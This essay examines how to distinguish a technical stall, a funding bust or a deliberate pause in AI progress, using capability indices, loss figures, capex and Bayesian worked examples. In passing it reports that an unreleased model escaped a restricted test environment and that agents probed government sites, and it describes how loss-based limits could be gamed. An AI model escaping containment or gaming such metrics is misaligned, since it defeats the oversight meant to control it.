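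AI companies rarely publish these figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist released some in November 2026 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*), and Anthropic's chief science officer followed two weeks later (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss doesn't capture what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese summary of Kaplan's figures adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. All three scores come from Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

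Moving compute from training to serving customers can also look like a technical problem. Suppose a developer doubles its stock of chips but cuts the share it uses for research and training from 60% to 30%. It has no more research compute than before, so its models will probably improve more slowly. Someone who compared that slower progress with the developer's *total* compute would conclude that scaling had stopped working. A company under pressure to earn revenue, or one in the middle of a bust, might well do this.

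### The false alarm of 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that scaling was failing, and Sparks (2024) collected their claims in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*. The Information had heard from OpenAI employees that Orion, the planned successor to GPT-4, wasn't reliably better at some tasks. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and Reuters quoted leading researchers who thought the old approach had reached its limits. Developers were also running out of unused human writing to train on. Sparks warned of a "Third AI Winter" unless companies found fundamentally new methods.

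OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, well above GPT-4's 126.2. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had already reached 142.7 in December 2024. By November 2025 the highest score was 153.

Epoch AI later found that the ECI's growth rate had nearly doubled in about April 2024, from 8 points a year to 15. It also found that METR's time horizon had begun to grow 40% faster in October 2024, one month before the alarm.

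The reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and has fallen a long way since. The exact shape of the loss curve is uncertain because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and changed how the models divide text into pieces.

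The mistake was to treat a stall in one method as a stall in AI. Two months before the alarm, OpenAI had already released a replacement, its first reasoning models. There may not be a replacement next time. A future alarm would be more convincing if pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning had all stopped producing gains, and no newer method was improving quickly.

### New releases and the lead over open models

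From September 2024 to June 2026, a model set a new ECI record every 53 days on average. The longest wait was 104 days, so three months without a record is not unusual.

A longer wait could still be misleading, because developers choose when to release a model. If a company normally takes two months to release a finished model and decides to take eight, its public progress will stop for six months while its research continues. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. Users can't see such a model, and public rankings usually don't include it.

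Another check is how far the best closed models lead open ones. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146.1 on the ECI in November 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed nearly seven months earlier. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used a different set of benchmarks and put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models.

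A shrinking gap between open and closed models could mean that closed models have stopped improving, that closed developers are holding models back, or that open developers have become faster. What open models do after catching up is more informative. If they stop at about the same level, both groups have probably hit the same technical obstacle. If they keep improving, the closed developers slowed for another reason, such as a lack of money or a decision to wait.

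### When companies slow down on purpose

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. In August 2026 it paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a restricted test environment (Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Condon (2026) dates the start of that pause to July and reports another in late September (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

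Neither pause is clearly visible in the ECI. The index had been flat since April, before the first pause began, and GPT-6 Astra broke the record between the two pauses. Research also continued. According to Fortune (2026), experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record high in mid-August.

Diverting some compute to safety would also be hard to see. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring has a 20% compute overhead. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up for a one-time reduction of that size in less than two months.

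An agreement between companies could slow AI much more. Pachocki wrote in September that AI companies hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much ...", and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

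OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal lacks an initial limit, an organisation to check compliance and a penalty for breaking the rules, so for now the proposal can't explain a flat capability record.

On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A loss limit set between the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

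Kaplan's objection matters for reading the data, because a limit on loss and a limit on general capability would look very different:

- **Under a limit on loss,** pretraining would level off while the ECI continued to rise through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 had the same shape without any limit, so the figures alone couldn't identify the cause.
- **Under a limit on capability,** the ECI would level off as well. Companies that had signed the agreement would stop near the same announced score, while others could pass it.

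In both cases developers would avoid the largest training runs, whereas in a technical stall they would carry them out and get disappointing results. This is probably the clearest difference, though outsiders would need audits or leaks to see it.

A deliberate slowdown could also end abruptly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers would keep discovering better methods during a slowdown and save them for later. Suppose an agreement held the ECI at 174 for a year, when it would otherwise have reached 188. If the agreement then collapsed, the next models might quickly get close to 188, whereas after a technical stall developers would have no saved methods to use.

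Larsen and colleagues also think developers could cheat by making a capable model's loss look bad. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Loss figures would become less trustworthy once companies had a reason to inflate them.

### The indicators in four cases

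The table sets technical and financial signs against four possible outcomes. It assumes that benchmarks remain hard enough to measure progress.

| Indicator | Fizzle | Technical slowdown | Bust while models improve | Deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record | Flat for years | Rises by perhaps 3–7 points a year | Keeps rising, but more slowly as compute growth falls | Levels off near an agreed limit, or keeps rising if the limit covers only pretraining |
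| METR's time horizon | Stops doubling | Takes a year or more to double | Doubles more slowly after a delay | Follows the ECI |
| Larger training runs | Take place, with little benefit | Help, but each gain costs much more | Help as before, but few developers can afford them | Developers postpone them |
| Open models | Catch up, then stop too | Narrow the gap | Depends on whose funding lasts | Catch up and may overtake, unless their developers also agree |
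| Releases | Frequent at first, with small gains, then rare | Continue, with smaller gains | Come from fewer developers | Companies announce delays and give safety reasons |
| Capex | Falls and stays low | Grows more slowly | Falls early | Holds up at first, with more chips serving customers |
| Credit | Tightens, then may recover without new AI lending | Tightens for weak borrowers | Tightens sharply | Tightens if investors expect the limits to last |

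One case can lead to another. For example, a long deliberate slowdown could disappoint investors and cause a bust. The table is therefore better for judging what is happening now than for predicting how it will end.

### A worked example with flat capex

Suppose the hyperscalers' capex doesn't grow for two quarters, while the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year. The first quarter without growth could be the fourth quarter of 2026, since the companies' forecasts imply about the same spending as in the third.

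Bayes' rule can combine these observations by multiplying each case's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence in that case, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The starting probabilities and chances below are invented for illustration. "Boom goes on" means that the flat quarters are only a pause.

| Case | Starting probability | Chance of two flat quarters | Chance of continued gains, given flat capex | Final probability |
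|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom goes on | 50% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| Technical slowdown | 20% | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| Bust while models improve | 15% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Fizzle | 10% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Deliberate slowdown | 5% | 30% | 20% | 2% |

For the bust, the product is 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.072, about half of the 0.143 total for all five cases.

Flat capex alone would raise the probability of a fizzle from 10% to about 19%, but the continued gains then reduce it to about 3%. The same two quarters therefore make a bust much more likely and a fizzle less likely. The 3% is only the probability that a fizzle has already begun, and a bust could still lead to one later.

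### Why related signs count only once

Other bad news would probably arrive at the same time. Nvidia's sales might stop growing, and lenders might charge AI companies more. Neither would be independent evidence of a bust, because Nvidia's sales depend on capex and lenders read the same reports as everyone else.

The starting odds of a bust against a continuing boom are 15 to 50, or 0.3. Two flat quarters are six times as likely in a bust, so seeing them raises the odds to 1.8. If flat Nvidia sales and higher borrowing costs are each also six times as likely in a bust, seeing both multiplies the odds by six twice more, to about 65 to 1, or a 98% chance of a bust rather than a continuing boom.

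But once capex is flat, flat Nvidia sales are likely in either case. Suppose the chance is 90% in a bust and 75% in a pause. Flat sales then multiply the odds of a bust by only 1.2. If higher borrowing costs are still twice as likely in a bust given the other two signs, the final odds are 1.8 × 1.2 × 2, or about 4.3 to 1. That is an 81% probability of a bust, which still leaves a 19% probability of a pause.

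Capability measures overlap in the same way. Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of progress using four measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All four cover many of the same models, so one delayed release could flatten them all. Capability measures overlap less with financial ones, because a company can have trouble borrowing while its researchers are making good progress.

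### How many quarters to wait

After two flat quarters with continued capability gains, the odds of a bust against a pause are 1.6 to 1 in the example. Suppose that in each later quarter, capex has a 50% chance of growing again if this is only a pause, and a 10% chance if a bust has begun. Each further quarter without growth then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After three more such quarters, the odds are about 9 to 1, so it takes five quarters without growth to become 90% confident that this isn't a pause.

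If pauses tend to last longer, with only a 30% chance of ending each quarter, the wait rises to nine quarters. A sharp fall in spending would make it possible to rule out an ordinary pause sooner, since ordinary pauses seldom include one.

Capability records can also take months to show a slowdown. Epoch AI calculates a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time if the current trend continues. When a record starts close to the trend, as Claude Fable 5's did in June, about three months must pass before a new record could barely beat it and still fall below that range. But Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is so far above the trend that the trend won't reach it until about April 2027. If the range keeps rising at its current pace, a record of 174 won't fall below it until about August 2027, nine months after Anthropic released the model.

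A slowdown would be even harder to detect. If the ECI now rose by 7 points a year instead of 14, it would stay within the range until mid-2028. It would take about a year to distinguish a slowdown of that size from a complete stall, because the two would then be 7 points apart, a little more than the full width of the error range on a typical leading model. The flat year after GPT-4 is a reason to wait even longer before calling a stall permanent.
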